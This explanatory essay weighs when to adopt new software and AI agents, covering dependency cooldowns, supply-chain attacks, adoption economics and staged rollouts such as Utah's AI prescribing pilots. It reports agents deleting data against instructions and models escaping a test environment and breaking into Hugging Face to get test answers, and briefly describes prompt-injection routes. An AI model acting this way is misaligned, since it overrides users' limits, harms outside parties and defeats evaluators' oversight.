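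OpenAI was among the companies that installed the malicious version of axios. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated process for signing the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran it. That process had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but it replaced the certificate anyway. It listed the lack of a minimum waiting period among the causes.

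OpenAI then began to add waiting periods across the company in stages. Before it had finished, another attack, on the TanStack packages, reached two employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the new settings would have prevented the download but that those two computers did not have them yet. The attackers stole a limited number of access credentials. Because OpenAI introduced the protection in stages, the employees who were last to receive it remained exposed for longer.

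### What a short wait lets through

A cooldown does little against an attacker who waits longer than the user. Cuttlesoft's *four supply chain attacks in three weeks is not a coincidence* (2026) describes a buyer who acquired more than 30 WordPress plugins, added hidden access to them and left it unused for eight months. A site owner who waited even six months to update would still have installed the malicious code before it did anything suspicious.

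The attacker who compromised XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, spent about two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer. The 21-incident review gives "2+ years" as the exposure, but that is the length of the preparation. The malicious releases were public for about five weeks before somebody discovered them, so waiting two months to install new releases would have protected users, but waiting seven days would not have.

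Harmful code can arrive without a new version. *Dependency cooldowns* notes that in a March 2026 attack on the security scanner Trivy, the attackers redirected existing version labels to malicious code. A project that had used the same version for months could therefore receive newly written malicious code. A cooldown may miss this, depending on how the tool measures a version's age, although the 21-incident review counts the attack as one that waiting would have blocked.

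Users of AI agents face a similar problem with skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a demonstration in which a harmless skill relied on an outside package without specifying a version. An attacker could later publish a malicious version of that package, and the skill would download it the next time it ran. A user who had waited a year and read every line of the skill would have found nothing malicious. The skill's author could prevent this by specifying the package's exact version.

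### Who uses cooldowns

Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular open-source projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the cooldown setting, 135 of them (9%) had turned it on. These projects tended to be larger, with a median of 360 contributors, compared with 179 for the rest. They also tended to have more updates to handle, with a median of 54 proposed by Dependabot over the ten months, compared with 19.

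Of the 92 projects that gave a reason, 83 mentioned security. In 43 cases, a program that checks a project's settings had prompted the change. Seven days was the most common wait and made up 64% of the general delays that projects set. The checking programs may have influenced that choice more than evidence did, since one of them, zizmor, warns by default about any wait shorter than seven days. No project gave up cooldowns altogether.

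The study did not measure whether the 135 projects suffered fewer attacks. The evidence that cooldowns work comes from reviewing known attacks to see who would have avoided them by waiting. That reasoning is sound for a single project that waits while others don't, but it doesn't show whether attackers would change their methods if many projects waited, or whether those who wait are free-riding on those who don't.

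### When the update is a repair

Some updates fix security flaws, and a user who delays those stays vulnerable. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, treated the decision as a balance between two risks. A patch may be faulty, and the chance of installing a faulty one falls with time as other people try it. Meanwhile, the chance of a break-in rises as more attackers learn about the flaw. If the work of installing the patch costs almost nothing, the best time to install it is the first moment when

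chance of a faulty patch × cost of recovering from it ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from that.

To estimate the chance of a faulty patch, one study examined 136 known flaws from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 24 had no patch. Suppliers later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches for the other 112, or 18%. Half of those problems were discovered within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days because a few took much longer, one of them 500 days.

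On these figures, if a patch has been out for 17.5 days and nobody has reported a problem, the chance that it is faulty has fallen from 18% to about 10%, because about 10 faulty patches remain among 102. If a break-in would cost the company five times as much as a faulty patch, the company should install the patch once the chance of a break-in reaches 2%.

Beattie and colleagues suggested waiting 10 or 30 days, because faults came to light more slowly after those points. The advice rests on only 20 faulty patches, and at least half of the faults were still unknown after 10 days. The researchers also had no good figures for the chance of a break-in, which they said each organisation had to estimate for itself.

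Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) supplied better evidence on the risk of delay in *Software Updates Strategies*. They collected public reports of about 350 campaigns between 2008 and 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that pursue chosen organisations over long periods. They compared the dates of the attacks with those of updates to five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, to see which attacks would have succeeded against companies that updated at different speeds.

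| Update policy | Updates installed in 12 years | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every update, immediately | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every update, one month late | 357 | 58–64% |
| Every update, three months late | 350 | 72–75% |
| Every update, seven months late | 337 | 86–88% |
| Only after somebody publishes a flaw in the current version, one month late | 44 | 61–67% |

Each range reflects uncertainty about dates, because the reports often gave only the month of an attack. The researchers therefore calculated the result twice, once assuming the update came first and once assuming the attack did. In the more favourable case, a one-month delay raises the chance of a successful attack from 22% to 58%, a 4.9-fold increase in the odds, and a three-month delay increases the odds 9.1-fold.

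The percentages apply only to a company that one of these groups attacks through one of the five programs, so an ordinary company's risk is far lower. The researchers also assumed that a group could keep using a flaw until the end of the study, which makes every policy look worse. But the direction of the results is clear, since even these skilled groups mostly used flaws that were already public. Of the 162 campaigns that exploited software flaws, 119 used only published ones.

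The last row of the table is the most useful for anyone who has to test updates before installing them. A company that installed only the updates that fixed published flaws did about as well as one that installed everything a month late, with 12% of the work. This comparison shows that two ways of being a month late are about equally risky, but a company that can install a security fix on the first day still has a considerable advantage over both. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the same comparison that software updates are "not the answer" to the question of how to be more secure.

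Cooldowns normally exempt security fixes because attackers may already know about the flaw in the version the user is running. Waiting on an ordinary update delays new features by a few days and helps protect the user against a malicious release. About 40% of the flaws in the study by Di Tizio and colleagues were first exploited before they were published, and another 27% within a month afterwards. GitHub explains that Dependabot proposes security updates immediately for this reason. A few projects in the study by Tanaka and colleagues went further and exempted all updates to security-critical packages, such as those that handle encryption.

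An attacker who has taken over a package could exploit the exemption for security fixes by announcing a flaw in the old version and publishing malicious code as the fix. Tools would then deliver that code without the usual wait. A person could check the announcement first, but that would take up time the exemption is meant to save.

### Early risk and lasting risk

A person who hasn't started using an agent has no old version with flaws to fix, so they lose only the agent's benefits by waiting. But they gain less from waiting than a package user does. A scanner can find malicious code in a package, and the registry then removes that version. Scanning won't find a line of code that makes an agent misunderstand "tidy up this folder", and a provider is unlikely to withdraw its agent because of a few such mistakes, so the user is waiting for gradual improvement.

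A simple model separates the part of the risk that improves from the part that doesn't. Let a user's monthly risk of a serious loss be

a·e^(−t/τ) + b,

where t is the number of months since the agent's release. The early risk, a, comes from faults that the provider finds and fixes. The time τ sets the speed of the repairs, and after τ months about 37% of the early risk is left. The lasting risk, b, stays the same however long the user waits.

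Suppose that a is 4%, τ is one month and b is 1%. The risk is then 5% a month on the day of release and 4% × e^(−2) + 1%, or about 1.5% a month, two months later. A user who waits those two months avoids 4% × (1 − e^(−2)), or about 3.5 percentage points, of early risk. They also avoid two points of lasting risk, but only because they don't have the agent, and they would avoid the same amount by giving it up for any other two months.

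Once this user starts, they still face the lasting risk of 1% a month. Over their first year of use, their risk adds up to about 12.5 points, just over a fifth less than the 16 points for someone who started on the day of release.

Whether waiting is worth it depends on the benefit the user gives up. If the agent would save the user $300 worth of time a month, the user should wait until the expected monthly loss from using it falls to $300.

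| Cost of one serious failure | Expected monthly loss at release | Expected monthly loss once early faults are fixed | Best time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $250 | $50 | Immediately |
| $10,000 | $500 | $100 | After three weeks |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $200 | After two months |
| $40,000 | $2,000 | $400 | Never |

Someone with little to lose does best to start immediately, and someone with a great deal to lose does best never to start. Only users in between gain much from choosing the right date. The person in the last row would do better to reduce the cost of a failure than to wait. If a backup that the agent can't reach cuts that cost from $40,000 to $5,000, that person can start immediately. The backup reduces the harm from both early and lasting faults.

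The same calculation applies to the seven-year rule for new drugs. With agents, however, the lasting risk may rise. Criminals may ignore a new agent until it becomes popular, as they may have done with OpenClaw, so a user who waits for the early faults to disappear could start using the agent just as criminals begin to attack it.

Some early mistakes also come from the user's inexperience rather than from flaws in the product. New users have to learn which permissions to grant and which requests the agent tends to misread. Someone who starts a year later can read about other people's mistakes but will probably still make some of their own.

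### New versions restart the clock

In the model, the agent changes only through repairs. In practice, providers keep replacing the underlying AI model and adding abilities, and each change can introduce new faults, so it is better to measure t from the last major change than from the original release.

Waiting once protects a user from the first release but not from later ones. Suppose the provider replaces the model every two months and each replacement brings back the full early risk of 4%. A user who waited two months at the start avoided 3.5 points of risk, but they then face another 3.5 points after every replacement. That adds up to about 21 points a year, more than the 12 points of lasting risk.

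If each replacement brings only a quarter as much early risk, the total falls to about five points a year. The true fraction probably varies widely between updates. A small correction may introduce hardly any new faults, while a new model that can also make payments may introduce more than the original release did. Users can't easily tell which kind of update they have, since the app may look the same.

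A user could wait again after every update by staying on the previous version. Package users do this routinely, but agents often change too quickly for this to work. OpenAI's two notices about its certificates listed version 0.119.0 of its coding tool Codex CLI on 10 April 2026 and version 0.130.0 by 13 May. The version number rose 11 steps in 33 days, or one every three days. Somebody with a seven-day cooldown would usually be about two versions behind. If their software instead waited for the newest version to be seven days old, it might never update.

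Providers also limit how long users can stay behind. After the axios attack, OpenAI announced that older versions of its Mac apps, including Codex and the Atlas browser, would receive no more updates after 8 May and might stop working. After the TanStack attack, it set another deadline of 12 June. It had good reason both times, because it was withdrawing certificates that attackers might have obtained. But a user who planned to keep a familiar version for six months could not rely on doing so.

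Staying on an old version also means missing security improvements. In Anthropic's tests of its browser agent, attacks that sometimes worked against an older model all failed against two newer ones with the latest safeguards. The newer models were therefore safer against known attacks, though they may have had new faults. A provider could reduce this tradeoff by releasing security fixes separately from new abilities, so that users could accept the fixes immediately and wait for the rest.

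### Data deleted by established coding agents

If early risk were the main problem, serious failures should become rare after an agent's first few months. Coding agents offer a rough test of this, because they have been widely used for longer than browser agents and people tend to notice when one deletes their data.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit had introduced the agent about ten months earlier, so a user who had waited six months would still have been exposed. After its chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, Replit began to separate the agent's development databases from customers' live ones. That change reduced the danger for Replit's customers but not for users of other agents.

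Established coding agents continued to destroy data in 2026. The company PocketOS lost a database in April, another user lost 48,000 files in September, and a report in November described the loss of a professor's notes. These cases are best treated as the users' own accounts, because people who lose data can show that it is gone but may not know why. The agent's logs are needed to establish whether the agent misread an instruction, used a permission that nobody meant it to have, or did exactly what the user asked.

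These cases show that waiting for a product to become established does not remove the danger. The size of the danger is unknown because nobody has published how many tasks the agents completed. Suppose people reported two deletions in a month when agents did a million tasks, and three in a later month when they did 100 million. Reported deletions would have risen by half, while the rate per task fell by 98.5%. Reported incidents can therefore increase even while agents are rapidly becoming safer.

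Even an accurate rate would not separate early risk from lasting risk. A deletion by a two-year-old product may come from a model that the provider introduced the week before, which would make it part of the new model's early risk. To tell the two apart, a provider would need to publish deletions per million tasks by how long each version had been in use. Users would have good reason to wait if the rate fell sharply in the weeks after each update, but not if it stayed level.

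For deletions, most of the risk after an agent's first few months is probably lasting risk. An agent can delete a database only if it has permission, and instructions remain ambiguous however mature the product is. Better models should misread them less often, but users may respond by giving agents longer tasks and broader access. Someone who waits a year and then gives an agent full control of the only copy of their data can still lose all of it in one mistake.

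## What happens if everyone waits?

Waiting protects a careful user partly because other people do not wait. If all 10 million users of the email agent from the earlier example held off for three months, nobody would have run into its rare fault by then. The agent would misdirect about 4,000 files in its first week of use, just as it would have three months earlier. When everyone waits, the delay helps only if somebody other than the users finds the faults in the meantime. In 2026, programmers argued over whether this happens with software packages.

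### The dispute over cooldowns

Between October 2025 and February 2026, at least five tools that install JavaScript or Python packages added a cooldown setting, which makes them wait before installing a new release, according to a list Willison published. In April, the software developer Cal Paterson argued in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a cooldown works only because people who haven't set one get hacked first. He accepted that it helps the person who uses it, but thought it indefensible as a rule for everyone.

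Paterson proposed a distribution queue instead. Package indexes such as npm currently publish a new version as soon as its developer uploads it. A queue would hold every new version for a few days, during which scanners could check it, anyone could read the changes, and volunteers could try it. The index would also notify the package's maintainers, which would alert anyone whose login an attacker had stolen. A queue would also protect programmers who install a package by hand and so bypass the cooldown in a project's settings.

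Debian, a version of Linux, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" collection. The Ruby package server gem.coop offers an optional 48-hour hold, according to Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026).

William Woodruff, whose review of ten attacks helped popularise cooldowns, replied in an online discussion of *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait are relying on security companies, not on victims. These companies scan new packages because finding malware brings them publicity and customers, and they would do so even if nobody had installed the package. He had argued earlier that some people will always want the newest version (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*).

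But if scanners can find attacks before anyone is harmed, there is no benefit in letting some people install a package early, and the index could hold it for everyone instead. Paterson made this point in the same discussion, and Woodruff agreed that a queue would be the better design but had practical doubts. Someone at the index would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the queue, and Python's index, PyPI, lets anyone publish, while Debian takes packages from a trusted group. Paterson suggested charging companies for faster reviews to help pay for the work.

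### The LiteLLM attack

The record contradicts one of Woodruff's examples of attacks found by scanners, which involved LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use AI models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded a version that stole passwords and access keys. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the company discovered the attack when the malware crashed an engineer's computer. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the official security advisory, credits a FutureSearch employee with reporting it.

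A plugin in the code editor Cursor depended on LiteLLM and downloaded the new version six minutes after the upload, according to FutureSearch's timeline. The engineer had not chosen to install it. A programming mistake then made the malware keep launching copies of itself until the engineer had to restart the machine. FutureSearch wrote to PyPI 68 minutes after the upload. Without the attackers' mistake, the computer would have kept working, and the discovery might have taken much longer.

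*LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes that the two malicious versions were reportedly available. FutureSearch could still download one of them after 66 minutes, so the total may have been higher. Downloads include automated copies and repeated installations, so the number of victims is unknown.

Security scanners can also be attacked. The attackers reached LiteLLM after a compromise of the scanner Trivy exposed an access token, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

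One case does not refute Woodruff's general claim. In the axios attack, automated scanners flagged the hidden component before the malicious version of axios appeared. Suppose scanners find 80% of malicious releases within a week, and the other 20% are discovered only after they harm someone. If everyone waits a week, the 80% harm nobody, and the 20% do their damage a week later. Having everyone wait would still be a great improvement, but waiting longer would add little protection against the attacks that scanners miss.

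People who install immediately may benefit when others wait. If 90% of users have a cooldown, an attack that lasts three hours can reach only the other 10%, so it earns the attacker about a tenth as much. Some attacks would no longer be worth carrying out, although patient attackers could switch to malware that stays dormant until the cooldown ends.

### Which agent failures need victims?

A malicious package contains the same harmful code for everyone, so one scanner can protect all its users. Woodruff's argument therefore applies fairly well to malicious agent skills. Paterson, who is building a public library of instructions for agents, plans two reviews of each upload. Moderators would look for attacks, and the agent's owner would check the upload for secrets such as access keys.

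Researchers can also find many prompt injections without harming anyone by planting instructions on their own web pages and attacking their own accounts. Brave's engineers did this with Perplexity's Comet.

Accidents are harder to find with a scanner. It can't detect that an agent will misread "send this to Sam" when a user knows two people called Sam and one of them works for a competitor. Ordinary tests will catch frequent mistakes, but rare accidents and slow harms mostly show up only in real use.

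Security companies also have less reason to look for accidents, because accidents bring them less publicity than attacks do. If all users waited, outsiders would probably still find many of the attacks, but the rarest accidents would remain undiscovered until people started using the agent.

### Two users and one hidden fault

Suppose Ana and Ben, two accountants, are thinking of using the same new agent. There is a 20% chance it has a fault that would cost each user $1,000. If it has no fault, it is worth $500 to each of them, or $450 if they start a month late. If one of them uses it for a month, both will know whether it is faulty.

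Starting now is worth 0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $1,000, or $200. Waiting while the other person starts is worth 0.8 × $450, or $360, because the one who waits never uses a faulty agent. If both wait a month and then start together, they lose time and learn nothing, so each expects only $160.

| | Ben starts now | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana starts now | Ana $200, Ben $200 | Ana $200, Ben $360 |
| Ana waits | Ana $360, Ben $200 | Ana $160, Ben $160 |

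Ana and Ben would each like the other to go first. If Ana thinks Ben will start with probability p, waiting is worth $360p + $160(1 − p) to her. Starting now is worth $200, so the two options are equal when p is 20%. If both are equally uncertain about each other, each starts with a probability of 20%, so there is a 64% chance that neither starts in the first month.

Each can then expect $200, the same as if they could not learn from each other, because the cost of hesitating cancels the benefit of learning. If they instead agreed that Ana would start and Ben would pay her $80, each could expect $280.

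### Delay in larger groups

*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) proves a similar result for any number of people. In its model, some members of a group privately learn that they have an opportunity to invest. Investment is likely to be more profitable when more people have this opportunity, but nobody can see how many others have it. In each period, everyone with an opportunity decides whether to invest or wait, and then sees how many invested. Other people's investments provide information but don't directly affect anyone's profit.

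Let V be the expected profit from investing now and W the expected profit from deciding in the next period, after seeing what others did. W increases with λ, the probability that each of the others invests now, because more investment reveals more. A delay also has a cost, so people multiply W by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1. When investing looks profitable but not overwhelmingly so, people settle on the value of λ at which

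V = δW(λ).

Investing now and waiting must be worth the same. If others were more likely to invest, everyone would prefer to wait and watch them, and if others were less likely to, there would be too little to learn from waiting. Each person therefore expects to earn V, the same as if nobody could observe anyone else. This result, which also holds for Ana and Ben, appears in Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper.

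Chamley and Gale found that beyond a certain group size, adding people increases the number who wait but not the rate of investment or the flow of information. In a very large group, a period of low investment ends in either a sudden surge or a collapse. Investment can collapse even when it would have been profitable, because too few people invested at first and the rest wrongly concluded that it wasn't worthwhile.

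By this reasoning, an agent with 10 million potential users might get hardly any more early adopters than one with 10,000. But in the model, everyone with an opportunity has the same information and the same potential profit. In reality, a programmer who expects an agent to save her ten hours a week has much more reason to start than someone who expects to save ten minutes. Such differences determine who goes first and make a complete standstill less likely.

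People in this model learn only from others' decisions, as when a firm adopts an agent because its competitors have. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) studied what happens when everyone learns from everyone else's results. Each person repeatedly chooses between a familiar option and one whose quality is unknown, which economists call a two-armed bandit problem, after a slot machine with two levers.

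The information is a public good, because one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. People therefore experiment too little. For example, suppose a month-long trial of an agent would cost a firm $200 in expected damage, and the result would be worth $50 to each of ten firms. The trial would produce $500 in benefits, but no firm would run it for its own $50. Even if one firm eventually needed the agent badly enough to try it, the other nine would have waited months for information they would gladly have paid for.

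Bolton and Harris also found an opposite effect. A firm may experiment more today if it expects a good result to persuade others to experiment, because it can then learn from them. This happens only if the others' results would be useful to the firm. In a related model, one success settles the question, so later results teach the firm nothing, and the whole group experiments no more than a single firm would alone.

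These results assume that people act only on their current beliefs about the unknown option. If they can also respond to each other's past behaviour, for instance by sharing results only with those who have shared theirs, they can reduce free-riding. In practice, members of an industry group could take turns testing new agents.

### How fast should society adopt a risky technology?

Economists have also asked what a planner who cared about everyone would do. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the more damage it does.

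The planner learns by waiting. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever come and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it were coming. As long as nothing happens, μ falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In the main example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%. The equation doesn't include the number of sectors using the technology, so the planner would learn just as much if nobody used it.

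Gradual adoption is then best, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 if the new one grows by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies more caution because the potential damage also grows faster, while the benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with those in the distant future. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about their inputs, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact figures.

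Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out during the first period is x, the share of society that has adopted it. If no harm appears, the probability of harm falls from μ to

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

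With μ at 20%, this gives 18% if a tenth of society adopts and 11% if half does. If nobody adopts, the figure stays at 20% however long the planner waits.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but the technology has a 28% chance of being harmful, in which case the damage would be 4. If the planner could learn nothing from adoption, it would stay away, because the expected damage of 1.12 exceeds the benefit. But if society can reverse its decision, full adoption in the first period loses only 0.12 on average and reveals whether the technology is harmful. With a 72% chance that it is safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, the experiment is clearly worthwhile.

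If society can't reverse its decision, the best choice with the same numbers is for about 43% of society to adopt in the first period, which is enough to learn something without committing everyone. With a 20% chance of harm, the planner would have everyone adopt if there were nothing to learn, but because there is, the best first step is adoption by about two-thirds of society. The table gives Gans's general results, in which an optimist is a planner who already expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

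| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From people's use of the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| From research or the passage of time | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

The two models therefore lead to different recommendations, mainly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning doesn't depend on adoption, while Gans assumes that it does. The harm from a mistake depends on how easily adoption can be reversed. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave this for future work.

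Which assumption suits agents better depends on the type of failure. Testers can learn about prompt injection without wide adoption, so a delay is useful if they spend it testing. Rare accidents are closer to Gans's model, though it overstates how much adoption is needed to reveal them. In his model, adoption by 1% of society has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm. But based on the earlier figures, if 1% of the email agent's 10 million eventual users had it, the company would almost certainly hear of its rare fault within a week.

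A small group can therefore supply most of the information about all but the rarest accidents, and widening the release sooner would mainly harm more people. Gans gives similar practical advice in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), which recommends more small-scale experiments rather than a pause in development.

### Who goes first, and what they are owed

A small early group protects everyone else, so it matters how people end up in it. Some are volunteers who enjoy new products and understand the risks. Others are employees whose manager switched the agent on, or people who never noticed a default setting. The FutureSearch engineer became an early user of the malicious LiteLLM version because of a plugin's settings.

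The order can also depend arbitrarily on time zone. In *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, a programmer called quad argues that the first people to install a new version are often in Asia and the Pacific, because many automatic updates run at midnight UTC, during their working day. quad bases this claim on experience rather than data. quad suggests that each project's software should spread updates over time, so that the burden doesn't always fall on the same people. One critic replied that organisations would put themselves in the last group, which would leave fewer people to find faults and make it more dangerous to be in the first group.

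Early users need enough information to decide whether to take part. The provider should tell them which failures it already knows about and how often they happen, what it hasn't tested, and what the agent will be able to access. Anthropic's attack rates for its browser agent are a good example of information about known failures, and are much more informative than the statement "This is a beta". Consent also requires a real alternative, such as keeping the old version or refusing the agent without losing the rest of the product.

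Compensation would be fair, and it would also give people a reason to go first. If the provider promised to cover the $1,000 loss, starting now would be worth $400 to Ana, more than the $360 she could expect from waiting for Ben. The promise would cost the provider an average of $200 per early user. It would also encourage people to report failures, because they would have to describe the damage to claim the money. However, the provider would have to guard against false claims and carelessness, and payment cannot undo some harms, such as the leak of a medical record.

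Current practice is often the opposite. Several of the limited releases described earlier were open only to subscribers who paid $100 to $200 a month, so early users paid extra and were the first to encounter the faults. They also got the benefits first, and many no doubt thought the price was worth it. But the price does not reflect the value of what the company and later users learn from them.

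Preventing losses that money can't repair is better still. Early users can start with tasks they can undo, such as sorting copies of files or drafting emails for approval. The company learns less about what happens when the agent acts alone, but it can still learn from the drafts. If a user corrects the recipient of an email before sending it, the company has a record of the mistake and the email doesn't go to the wrong person.

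### People who never chose to take part

A release to 1,000 users can affect many more people. If each user's agent writes to ten different outsiders, the release reaches 10,000 people who never agreed to the trial and may not know about it. If an accountant's agent sends a client's tax return to a stranger, the client suffers the main harm, while the accountant gets the benefit of using the agent. The client can't avoid this risk by waiting, because the accountant decides when to adopt the agent.

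The theories of free-riding suggest that people adopt too slowly because they ignore the value of their experience to others. Harm to outsiders has the opposite effect. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they may cause. Both problems can occur with the same AI agent. For example, accountants may be too slow to try it on their own calendars and too quick to let it send their clients' files.

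A single rule to speed up or slow down adoption would therefore make one of these problems worse. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing risky uses, or banning the most dangerous ones until the technology has proved fairly safe and leaving other uses unrestricted. A provider could similarly restrict only the riskier uses, letting early users' agents organise files and draft messages freely but requiring a person to approve anything sent to an outsider.

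Liability would also make users and providers take harm to outsiders into account. In other work, Gans finds that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, often do better than advance restrictions. But the injured person has to know that an agent was involved, and a client who learns that a criminal has her tax return may not know how he got it. She would also have to show what the agent did and find somebody able to pay.

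Agents could at least identify themselves as agents in their messages and include an address for reporting mistakes. This would also help the company find faults, because someone who receives a file by mistake can see that it wasn't meant for them, even if the user never notices.

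## What should decide when a rollout widens?

A provider can stage how much an agent may do without approval, as well as how many people can use it. For example, the provider might let the agent draft messages but require a person to approve anything sent to an outsider. The two restrictions limit different kinds of damage, so the decision to widen a release should consider both.

### Four things a provider can stage

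| What widens | A cautious first stage | What the caution limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 subscribers | How many people suffer a failure | The worst loss that one person can suffer |
| Permissions | The agent can write emails but not send them | What a single error can do | Errors in the actions it is still allowed |
| Stakes of the tasks | The agent sorts copies of files | What an error costs | Ignorance of how it handles important tasks |
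| Human review | A person approves each action | How many errors take effect | Errors that the reviewer also misses |

Suppose an agent pays bills from accounts that hold $40,000 each, and once in a million payments it sends the whole balance to the wrong place. If each user makes ten payments a week, this will happen about once every two years among 1,000 users and about ten times a week among a million. Starting with few users makes the worst single failure rarer but doesn't reduce the harm it does, because the person affected loses $40,000 in either case.

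A payment limit of $500 a day would cut that loss to $500 for everyone, including the first 1,000 users. The limit has to cover a whole day because an agent can repeat a mistake before anyone notices.

A product can do damage before it has any customers, depending on which systems it can reach. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One of these went undetected for months.

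Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination than individually. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal a user's email only if the agent can read outside content, see private messages and send data out. A provider should therefore assess each new permission together with those the agent already has.

Human review prevents harm and gives the provider information. In the earlier example, the company needs 600,000 tasks for a 95% chance of hearing about at least one file the email agent misdirected, because users report only a quarter of them. If users instead approve every message and correct 90% of the wrong recipients, the company has a record of each correction and needs only about 167,000 tasks for the same chance. When approval ends, the company loses the protection and most of the information at the same time. The 90% figure is probably optimistic, because someone who has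 approved 5,000 correct messages in a row may have stopped reading them.

### Utah's acne pilot

Two pilots of AI prescribing in Utah change the amount of human review and the stakes of the task in stages, more than they change the number of users. Under Utah Code, the state can let a company use AI despite a rule that would otherwise prevent it, and can require safeguards and reports in return.

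On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month, upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health. The AI scores the acne and recommends a treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins and that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

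The state lets the AI prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, or any other medicine taken by mouth. It must also turn away or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. The office calls these automatic exclusions "hard stops."

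In Utah's AI prescribing pilot, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For later patients, up to the 500th, they review the AI's decisions afterwards, and they check a weekly sample after that, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, also puts the end of the second stage at 500 prescriptions, but KSL quotes Nolla's medical adviser as saying that this stage covers about 500 further patients. The state says that two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and it describes the last stage as a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

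If the physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the upper bound on the error rate is 3% by the rule of three. At that rate, 300 of the next 10,000 patients would receive a seriously wrong prescription. After 500 patients without an error, the bound falls to 0.6%, which is 60 patients in 10,000. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500.

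To advance, the AI must agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no hard stops. If it disagreed in five of the first 100 cases, its true disagreement rate could still be about 10%. The evidence on hard stops may be even weaker, because it comes only from patients who should trigger one. If ten of the first 500 patients should be turned away and the AI catches all ten, it could still be missing as many as 26% of such patients.

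Errors become harder to find once physicians check only a sample. Suppose the AI issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and two are seriously wrong. A random 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Patients' weekly check-ins may catch some errors that the sample misses, such as one that causes a painful rash.

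Neither Nolla nor the state appears to have published results from the pilot's first two months.

### The earlier renewal pilot

Results are available from a pilot that began in January 2026, in which an AI built by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a $4 service that covers about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. The AI reads a photograph of the old label, checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in the patient's health.

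Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals go to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement names measures of success, such as how often the physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figures for them.

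A third company, Legion Health, has stricter terms for renewing psychiatric medicines. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion's AI must exceed 98% agreement over the first 250 requests, then reach 99% over the next 1,000.

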